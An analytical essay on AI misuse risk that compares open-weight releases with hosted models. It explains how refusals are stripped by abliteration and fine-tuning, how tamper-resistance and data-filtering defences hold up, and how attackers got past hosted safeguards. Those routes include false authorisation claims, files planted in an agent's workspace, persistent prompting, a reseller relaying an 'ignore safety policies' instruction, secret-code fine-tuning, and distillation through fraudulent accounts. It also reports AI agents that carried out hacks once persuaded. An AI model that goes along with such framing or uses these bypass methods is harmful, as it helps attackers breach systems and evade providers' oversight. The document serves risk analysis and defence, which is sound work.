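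Stability AI looks more like the hotel in how foreseeable the harm was. Hoffmann points out that sexual deepfakes were neither a new problem nor a new capability, because image generators have existed since about 2017. A developer in 2022 could easily have foreseen how some people would use a better one. Meta could foresee that LLaMA would leak, but it would have had trouble predicting a particular crime that would result.

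A developer can't reasonably be expected to foresee what one stranger will do with a model, but can predict fairly well how many people in a million will misuse it, even though each of them chooses freely. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use an image generator to humiliate somebody. A developer who shares it with 50 colleagues has about a 0.5% chance of giving it to such a person. A developer who publishes it and gets a million downloads should expect about 100 such people to have it.

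The number of users isn't enough to decide the matter, though. A supermarket chain that sells a million knives can also expect some to be used in stabbings, but it would be absurd to ask it to stop selling them. Nearly every buyer needs a knife for cooking, and if one shop turned away a would-be attacker, they could go to another. With enough users, some harm is predictable, and the developer then has to consider whether it could have prevented that harm by reasonable means.

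Victims usually can't prevent the harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* reports that in most of the 499 incidents it covers, the people harmed had not used the system. A woman shown in a deepfake, for example, had no chance to decline the software's terms or turn on its filter. The police may catch the user, but only afterwards. The developer can act beforehand and for all users at once, for example by removing sexual images from the training data or by keeping the model hosted. A developer who could easily have done this and chose not to has little excuse.

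The excuse is better when preventing misuse would make the model much less useful. Hoffmann notes that a model cannot know what a user intends, so a safeguard that stops it from writing phishing emails will probably also stop some ordinary emails. In her view, a system that nobody could misuse would often be barely useful. It would be unfair to blame a developer for crimes it could have prevented only by making its product useless. The excuse is also better if an equally good model is already free to download.

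The defence therefore works for a developer whose generally useful tool occasionally helps someone do something terrible, but not for one who could foresee a particular kind of harm and could easily have prevented much of it. In that case the user is to blame for the harm and the developer for making it more likely, regardless of who legally has to pay. OpenAI could not use this defence for the break-in at Hugging Face, because no user acted between its decisions and the damage.

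### Different causes need different repairs

A malfunction is usually fixed by improving the system. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and Hoffmann reports that it miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of them because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes. After a breach, the owner has to close the security gap and replace any stolen passwords, as Hugging Face did. Misuse is handled by acting against the user, such as by closing an account or bringing a criminal case.

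The owner can repair an unsafe exposure only by changing who gets access or what they get. With an open-weight model, the owner can do this only before publication.

Tighter access can also hurt people with good reasons to use a model. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, its staff sent records of the attack to hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

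Improving the model is the natural response to a malfunction, but it can make an unsafe exposure worse. Early image generators often drew hands with too many fingers, so the victim of a deepfake could point to the hands as evidence that the picture was fake. Fixing the hands improves the model for honest users but takes that evidence away from victims. Similarly, a model that makes fewer coding mistakes will write more reliable ransomware. Training the model to refuse more often would help mainly on a hosted service.

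Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far had only a weak connection with how capable a model is, and many of her examples involve simple systems with a single purpose. This does not necessarily contradict the argument here, because her finding covers every kind of harm, including malfunctions, which better systems should cause less often. A better translator at Facebook would have given the police no reason to arrest a man for writing "good morning", whereas a better version of Stable Diffusion in 2022 would have let the 4chan users make more convincing deepfakes.

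## Published weights: why safeguards do not hold after release

Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection if the people making those requests can modify the model. A developer who publishes weights loses control of the software around the model, the model's own behaviour and the copies, and each loss disables a different kind of safeguard.

Someone who runs a model at home can leave out the filters around it. They can also remove its trained refusals, which are part of the weights, by training the model further on examples of compliance or by editing the weights directly, a technique known as abliteration. The modified model usually keeps most of the original's abilities and will answer nearly anything.

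The developer also can't monitor or recall the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month and that OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

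Researchers are developing ways to recognise copies of a released model. A developer can hide an identifying pattern in the weights, and statistical tests can show whether one model descends from another. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting, which helps the police even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. But the methods only identify a copy that investigators already have. They can't find a copy on somebody's laptop or reveal what its owner has asked it.

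### Why the holder of the weights has the advantage

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of word fragments, and developers mostly add refusals afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically puts a thin "wrapper" over them. Teaching a model to refuse questions about nerve gas takes far less text than teaching it chemistry. Teaching it to stop refusing also takes far less, because the model still has the chemistry knowledge.

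The developer also has to publish the model with whatever defences it can devise before release, and the published weights never change. Attackers can work on them for years, using methods that nobody had thought of at release. On their own computers, they can fail as often as they like, using up only time and electricity, whereas fifty failed attempts on a hosted service might get an account closed and show the provider what to fix.

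If one skilled enthusiast removes the refusals from a model and uploads the modified version, people with no skill can download it. It therefore matters less how hard removal is for a typical criminal than how hard it is for the most capable person willing to do it and share the result.

Attackers are constrained by wanting the model to stay useful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to be as compliant as possible regardless of other damage, and its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but get most answers wrong. But attackers can stop before the damage becomes serious. When Hossain and colleagues limited the loss to a tenth of the original score, they still made all 21 models in their main tests highly compliant with harmful requests.

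Some people weaken the safeguards without meaning to. In the same tests, fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to take medical notes may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, because its doctors don't make harmful requests.

A model's size gives limited protection against tampering. In a few preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues found models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters about as easy to tamper with as ones with eight billion. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at the US military academy West Point, reports that the difficulty rises with size, but that researchers have removed refusals even from Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Few people could run such a model at home, but somebody could host a modified copy and sell access to it, perhaps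 from a country whose police would not interfere.

### How cheap removal is, and how many modified models exist

In May 2026, the Financial Times used software from a public code site to remove refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The modified model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety company, also questioned a modified version of Google's Gemma 3, which wrote code for stealing credit card details. The report does not say whether the code worked. Google replied that abliteration, a technique for removing refusals, is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

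Both models were more than a year old by then, but the safeguards on newer ones seem no harder to remove. The software's creator told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Removal was already cheap before such tools existed. CTC Sentinel cites a 2023 experiment in which less than $200 of computing cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to about 1%. That experiment required skilled researchers, whereas the newer software automates nearly all of the work.

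Models with their refusals removed have become more common as removing refusals has become easier. The US broadcaster NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, whose refusals were removed by editing the weights directly, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News). The count leaves out models whose refusals people removed by further training, but many of the entries are probably the same few popular models in different sizes and file formats.

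The academic survey *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found more uncensored models by looking for every kind. Testing all of the roughly 700,000 language models on Hugging Face would have taken a single machine 13 years, because each takes at least ten minutes to install. Lin and colleagues relied on what uploaders say about a model's origins. For example, if someone has fine-tuned an uncensored model on a collection of toxic replies, the result is almost certainly uncensored too. They drew a network of 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, labelled 1,218 models they already knew were uncensored, and used software to infer labels for the rest. The software identified 11,598 uncensored models. They tested 84 of these at random and all were uncensored, so an error rate above about 4% is unlikely. A third of the 11,598 had also spread to five other hosting platforms.

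The survey dates from August 2025. Its total is larger than NPR's later one because it includes models that people modified by any method, as well as models that never had refusals.

Lin and colleagues also looked for people using these models. Of 188 web applications they found through directories of AI tools, 52 ran on uncensored models. Their services included erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and help with hacking. One application reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members were teaching newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for chatbots sold for criminal use.

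Download counts are much larger, but they do not measure harmful use. The creator of the removal software, who has an interest in it looking popular, says people have made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. The most downloaded model in the survey, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer published without moderation and that other developers build on. A download may come from a student, a fraudster, or a company's server that fetches the same file every time it restarts. A single download can also supply a website with thousands of customers, and the count omits copies that people share directly.

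Many people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. NPR's sources mention security researchers and police officers who simulate terrorist attacks, and a crime novelist might want one too. The evidence of harmful use in NPR's report is anecdotal. A member of a chat room that supports Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and someone on a cybercrime forum recommended the software that removes safeguards to a person planning scam calls. Because the models run on people's own computers and no provider keeps records, outsiders may never get much better evidence.

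### What modified models agree to do

Measuring which requests a modified model will comply with is easier, because anyone can download one and test it. In July 2026 Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in CTC Sentinel. His team asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright in 57% of the answers, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. Two of the 27 were modified models that third parties had put online, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

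The open-weight models that still had their refusals did not do especially badly. Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, along with Anthropic's hosted Claude. But many refusals were shallow in both open-weight and hosted models. Compliance with the same requests rose from 17% to 42% when the requester claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a wish to cause harm.

The pilot was small, covering 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list and only two modified models. The team asked each question once, without follow-up. Real users rephrase a request when a model refuses, so the compliance figures for ordinary models are probably too low. The figures for the two modified models may overstate how useful those models are, since removing refusals can damage a model and some of their answers may have been wrong.

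OpenAI published a test of removing the safeguards from gpt-oss, although Hadley says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has done so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no other known case of such a test before the release of a leading open-weight model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can argue that refusals are easy to remove only because nobody designed them to resist removal. Tamper-resistant training tries to add that resistance. During training, the developer simulates an attack by removing the refusals from a copy of the model and recording how the weights changed. The developer then adjusts the original model so that it would still refuse after a similar change.

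*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a recent version called PATCHER. Write θ for the model's weights and δ for the change that a simulated attack makes to them. PATCHER adjusts θ to make this sum small:

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

Here L measures how far the model is from giving the safe answers in a set of examples. The first term measures this for the model after the attack, the second measures it for the model as released, and α sets the balance between them. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER uses each δ for many steps of defence before computing a new one. This lets it train against longer attacks than earlier methods could.

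In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER helped a lot against some attacks and hardly at all against others. After one attack, the protected model complied with 18% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. After an attack that used different training data, the figures were 71% and 76%. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can try several datasets and keep whichever works best.

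Earlier defences have performed worse when tested by outsiders than when tested by their inventors. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the best result outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of examples. The gap is unsurprising, since inventors naturally test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

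Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench* to test models with more realistic attacks. They ran 40 trials of each of nine kinds of tampering on every model, using different settings. From these they kept the most harmful result that left the model useful. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. After the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. One of the five, hardened with a method called TAR, scored 0.12 lower than the unprotected original. But the hardening had also cut its score on the test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 45% to 18%, making it much less useful.

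Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none held up against the full set of attacks without ruining the model. How well a defence worked depended heavily on the size of the attack. They tuned two of the defences against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. After this attack, a model scored 0.07 with one of these defences, Booster, and 0.56 without it. After a full-strength attack, models with any version of either defence scored at least 0.82.

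The weak attack resembles an accident, such as a company fine-tuning a model on customer emails that include a few vile ones. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth doing for honest users. It will not stop someone who wants to remove the model's refusals, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights should judge the model as if it had no refusals.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous material out of the model's training. If a model was never trained on information about pathogens, removing its refusals would make it answer questions about them, but the answers would not be useful.

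O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological weapons filtered out. Their software flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

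O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect using questions on related subjects, such as virology and genetics. The answers to these questions are not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance when they evaluated each possible answer without being shown the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted tampering far better than models with earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens), and the models resisted substantially throughout. Defences that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one of those defences, but it left the filtered models as ignorant of the missing subjects as before.

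Ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which might cost $100 or so to rent, and running it several times longer would also be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is the training data. Another team had spent more than $200,000 making the biology documents and related datasets and tests, and truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to collect. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which O'Brien and Casper also worked on, says it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

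Even if the data is expensive, someone only has to pay for it once. If a state laboratory trains the missing knowledge back into a model and a disgruntled employee leaks that model, everyone else can use it for free.

Newer work suggests that filtering training data can become more effective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the harmless text. The method also withstood adversarial fine-tuning and worked better as models got larger.

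In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also trained the model against the unwanted knowledge, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. While the model learned from text without any medicine, they repeatedly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. But the model had only one billion parameters, and the method may not work on models hundreds of times larger.

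Data filtering may work less well on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, and recommends tests on models with more than seven billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also much weaker than the best open-weight models of similar size. The only leading model with a published test of filtering is OpenAI's gpt-oss, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI found filtering ineffective. That result may reflect OpenAI's method more than the limits of filtering in general, but it is hard to tell because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

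### Why hacking is harder to filter out than virology

Filtering training data works best on precise facts that appear in few places. For example, a model learns from specialist papers which viruses are good at carrying genes into which cells, and if those papers are removed, it has almost nowhere else to learn this.

Filtering training data works badly on general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text to get better-behaved models, some of those models were easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so there is no particular set of documents to remove. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model that was never trained on dangerous material may be too "naive" to recognize malicious use.

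Most of the knowledge needed for hacking is ordinary programming knowledge. Someone breaking into a server has to understand how servers store data, how they exchange messages and what mistakes programmers make, and the people who build and repair servers need to understand the same things. If a developer deleted every page that mentions hacking from the training data, the model would still learn to read code and find bugs in order to fix them, and finding a bug is much of the work of exploiting it. If the developer deleted the ordinary code too, the model wouldn't be able to program, and hardly anyone would download it.

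Even text explicitly about security is plentiful, and defenders need it. *RedSage* (2026) describes a security assistant for which much of the training text came from ordinary web pages. The collection, which includes some general text, contains about 52 million documents. That number isn't directly comparable with the 24,453 biology documents, which are a specialised collection rather than a sweep of the web, but security is clearly a common enough subject that people would miss it if a developer left it out.

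*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones. For now, it seems realistic to publish a capable model that knows little about engineered viruses, but nobody has shown how to publish one that programs well and can't hack.

### When a document supplies the missing knowledge

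A filtered model can still use knowledge that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and then asked their own models these questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. An attacker may therefore not need to fine-tune a filtered model, because they could paste in a textbook chapter or connect the model to a search engine.

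One method, circuit breaking, did stop the models from using the abstracts. Developers apply it after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, so the model does badly on that topic even when the prompt contains the answer. But fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, as it does other safeguards that developers add late. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

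This failure may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds only limited help. Their test was also easy, because they designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Planning an experiment from forty papers that contradict one another is much harder, and a model trained on virology might do far better at it than one without that training.

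Human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no known direct test of this in large models. If it is true, filtering would still greatly hinder an amateur who doesn't know what to look for, but it would hinder a trained biologist less, because the biologist could tell the model which papers to read.

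## Hosted models: how an interface can still expose harmful capabilities

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can still change who may use it, and for what, months after release. This usually makes hosting safer than publishing the weights, but people still do harm with hosted models, either because the provider hardly tries to stop them or because it tries and fails.

### What the provider keeps

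A provider can refuse a request, log it, ban the account behind it, update the model or its filters, or withdraw the model, but it can't take back an answer it has already given. A user who received working ransomware still has it after the provider closes the account.

Monitoring requests, banning users and withdrawing models all have drawbacks for the provider. People tell chatbots very private things, and a hospital or law firm may insist that the provider keep no logs, in which case the provider can check each request only while processing it. Banning a user loses a paying customer, who may have done nothing wrong. Withdrawing an old model breaks products that other companies have built on it, so providers have a reason to keep selling old models alongside new ones.

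### Models that rarely refuse

The Beijing company Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 both as a download and through an API. For similar coding work, the API can cost as little as a quarter of the price of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The model refused none of the tasks when SaferAI, a non-profit, tested it on hacking and on biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

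The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff sent the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. It refused most of them, even when the staff added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals. The staff also gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. It did not refuse any of these, although each task could run to 300 messages.

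The most likely reason for the difference is that the ten tasks did not mention a malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks may not have mentioned one either, which would explain why its result looks so much worse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results cover only the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model. Z.ai may have filters around its API, and CAISI warns that tests through the API could give different results. If there are no effective filters, Z.ai's customers can get a hosted model to help with attacks without tricking or modifying it.

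Attackers using GLM-5.2 would be getting help from a weaker model: it scored 21% on CAISI's full set of browser flaws, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. However, CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters switched off, and the public versions have them on. An attacker may get more help from a mediocre model that never refuses than from a better one that often does. Z.ai seems to take the risk more seriously now, since it delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

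### Harmful requests that look like honest work

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. A tester and a criminal may send a model the same request, and the model can't check whether the sender has the company's permission.

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had got round AI models' safeguards between May and August, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. The groups often presented their attacks as authorised security tests, and some placed files in an AI agent's working folder to make the job appear approved. The more skilled groups wrote careful scenarios, while the less skilled ones sometimes pressed the model aggressively to accept their claims.

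The groups relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run programs by itself. One group had a "supervisor" agent choose each step from a prepared plan and an "executor" agent carry it out. That group hacked at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). A Russian-speaking group, which could start a seven-stage attack with a single command, stole corporate customers' data from an American software company.

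The least skilled attacker was in Indonesia and used more than 800 sets of ready-made instructions for Claude Code, most of them from public code sites. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* reports that this attacker sometimes had to prompt the model manually to keep it trying, but still got into several Indonesian government domains and some private companies. Geller reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026) that CrowdStrike concludes the main barrier to scaling up such campaigns is the cost of tokens rather than the engineering.

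The groups almost always used older models, which are cheaper. They also switched between models to exploit differences in their safeguards, which vary even among models from the same company. A provider can reduce this risk by applying its newest filters to its old models or by withdrawing them.

CrowdStrike could study these groups because all four had left their own servers open to the internet. It would not have found more careful groups this way, so these four may not be typical. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks. It has only moderate confidence in its broader conclusion that AI agents are making basic break-ins a commodity.

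Other attackers get past refusals by persisting. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) describes a group that used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including records on 195 million people. Claude refused at first, but the hackers sent more than 1,000 prompts to get round its safeguards and convince it that they had permission to test the systems. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the theft, says the hackers also used ChatGPT to analyse data. OpenAI says its models refused the requests that broke its rules. Both providers banned the accounts, but too late to prevent the theft.

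### Finding 100 harmful requests among ten million

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good detector flags are harmless. This makes it harder for a provider to notice a malicious account, even one that sends a thousand suspicious prompts.

Take an invented service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious requests and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the results look like this:

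| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are malicious. If the provider blocked everything the detector flagged, it would turn away about 10,000 harmless requests a day. Some would come from people doing urgent security work. For example, hosted models blocked requests from Hugging Face staff who were investigating a break-in. If employees read every flagged request instead, at five minutes each, the provider would need about 105 people working eight-hour days.

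Looking at accounts instead of single requests makes this much easier. Suppose the 100 malicious requests come from five accounts that send 20 each, while a million honest accounts send ten each. The detector will flag about 19 of the 20 requests from each malicious account. If its mistakes are random, an honest account has about a one in eight million chance of getting three or more flags in a day. A rule that picks out accounts with at least three flags would almost certainly find all five malicious accounts and pick out an honest one about once every eight days.

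In practice, the detector will keep wrongly flagging the same penetration testers, because their legitimate requests look like a criminal's. If the service has 200 of these testers, the provider will have 205 accounts to investigate, of which only five are malicious. That is few enough for people to review, and identity checks can help to sort them. The provider can ask who the tester works for and whether the company being tested has agreed. A criminal can forge the answers, but this takes effort and may leave evidence for the police.

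An attacker can also defeat the rule by sending one malicious request from each of 100 accounts, so that no account gets more than one flag. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong together, for example by checking whether they share a payment card or send requests at the same time. Identity checks also help, because they make 100 accounts more expensive to open.

### False accounts and resellers

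Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes services that get around this by opening accounts under false pretences and reselling the access. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. When a provider bans an account, the reseller replaces it. kv.by reports that one of CrowdStrike's four groups, whose members probably spoke Chinese, reached Claude through a service of this kind.

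Resellers make account histories much less informative, because one account may carry requests from dozens of unrelated people and an attacker's requests may be spread over hundreds of accounts. The network described by Anthropic mixed traffic from different customers, which made abuse harder to detect.

Resellers also serve criminals directly. According to SC Media's *Kriminal AI service bypasses guardrails by renting legitimate AI models*, a service called Kriminal sells unrestricted help with hacking and fraud but has no model of its own. It sends its customers' messages, along with an instruction to ignore safety policies, to models such as Grok and Claude through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. It buys web searches from another company. Each supplier sees only its own part of the business, which makes Kriminal hard to shut down.

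Providers can see more of a reseller's network of false accounts if they share what they know. Anthropic says it gives technical details of suspicious traffic to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types most often used to open false accounts. These checks will delay some students and small companies, but a reseller can replace banned accounts only while new ones are easy to open.

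### Stolen keys and open servers

Some criminals steal access instead of buying it. Software identifies itself to an API with a key, which works like a password. Anyone who copies a company's key can send requests in its name, and the company pays for them. If the provider notices the abuse, it will seem to come from the company. A ban would then cut off an honest customer, while the thief could switch to another stolen key.

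A company that runs a model on its own server may also leave it open to the internet with no password. To see who looks for such servers, the security company Symantec set up a decoy in the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that treated the decoy as a real model and sent it a complete set of instructions for finding vulnerable computers, stealing databases and passwords, and installing software that generates cryptocurrency for the attackers. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. To prevent refusals, the instructions described reading other people's passwords and keys as ordinary development work.

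The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out that Symantec does not say how many attackers were involved or how many victims the tool had. One attacker can use thousands of addresses, so the numbers are better evidence of widespread scanning than of widespread hijacking.

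If the owner left the server open by mistake, using it without permission is a breach rather than unsafe exposure. But it gives the attacker much the same advantages as a model with no monitoring, because an owner who doesn't know the server is open is unlikely to watch for abuse, even though they could log and block requests. The attacker also gets free tokens, which matters a good deal if CrowdStrike is right that the cost of tokens is the main limit on larger campaigns.

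### Customers who retrain a hosted model

When a provider lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, each customer gets a private version trained on the examples they upload. If those examples show a model answering harmful requests, the private version can stop refusing such requests, just as a downloaded model can.

The provider can inspect the training examples and reject harmful ones, but Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A customer could also disguise harmful examples, for instance by first teaching the model a secret code using innocent sentences, then training it on harmful answers written in that code. Someone checking the data would see only gibberish, which is suspicious but hard to judge.

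A fine-tuned model is still easier to control when it is hosted. The provider can test the private version with harmful requests before the customer uses it, and can delete it later. It can also keep its usual filters, since fine-tuning doesn't affect them. These filters would catch an ordinary request for ransomware even if the model no longer refused it, but they would probably miss one written in the secret code.

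### Copying a model through its answers

The methods above work only while the attacker has access to the hosted model. Distillation, which trains another model to imitate the hosted model's answers, gives the attacker a separate model to keep. The attacker can also have the hosted model grade the new model's work and use the grades in training. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

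In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs without permission. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. That is roughly 700 messages per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Many of the prompts were also harmless on their own, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst.

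Anthropic says it identified the campaigns from patterns across accounts. The accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Those it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, and it moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

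Fortune (2026) treats these claims as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly at the time of publication. Anthropic competes with them and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in showing that their progress depends on American models. Just Security reports that OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect answers. OpenAI is also a competitor, but accounts of the same behaviour from two companies with separate records are better evidence than one company's account. It is much less clear how much the Chinese models improved as a result, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure that.

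It is also unclear how much dangerous ability spreads this way. In its account, Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and does not mention attempts to extract knowledge about weapons. Still, a model that gets better at coding and tool use will probably get better at hacking. Anthropic also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

The risk is greatest when the company that made the copy publishes the copy's weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with their models. People can then download a capability that they could previously use only through a hosted interface. Anthropic can ban the accounts that collected the answers, but it can't delete the answers or withdraw a model that someone else has trained on them.

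### What a provider can still see and stop

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI would probably detect and ban an attacker who used ChatGPT, whereas no provider can see someone running GLM-5.2 on their own computer. The claim about ChatGPT is a little optimistic, because the hackers in the Mexican case got the data they wanted before the bans stopped them, and all four groups CrowdStrike described got past the safeguards of commercial models.

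Bans also achieve less when attackers can switch to other models. CrowdStrike found both Claude and DeepSeek's open-weight models on the four groups' servers, and the espionage group Vapor Panda used DeepSeek with another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). An attacker who loses access to Claude may continue with an open-weight model, which nobody can take away, though perhaps more slowly or with more mistakes.

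Unlike publishing the weights, hosting a model still lets the provider observe misuse and revoke access. These controls help only if the provider looks for misuse and acts on what it finds. A provider that never checks its logs gives attackers nearly as much freedom as a download would, although it can start checking at any time.

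## How much harm a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. An attacker who loses access to one model can often switch to another. Likewise, some people who do harm with a newly released model would have done it with an older one, so the release didn't cause all of that harm.

### A formula with invented numbers

For one kind of misuse, such as breaking into hospitals' payment systems, a rough formula is:

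> added harm = attempts × (success rate with the release − success rate without it) × harm per success − harm that defenders prevent by using the model

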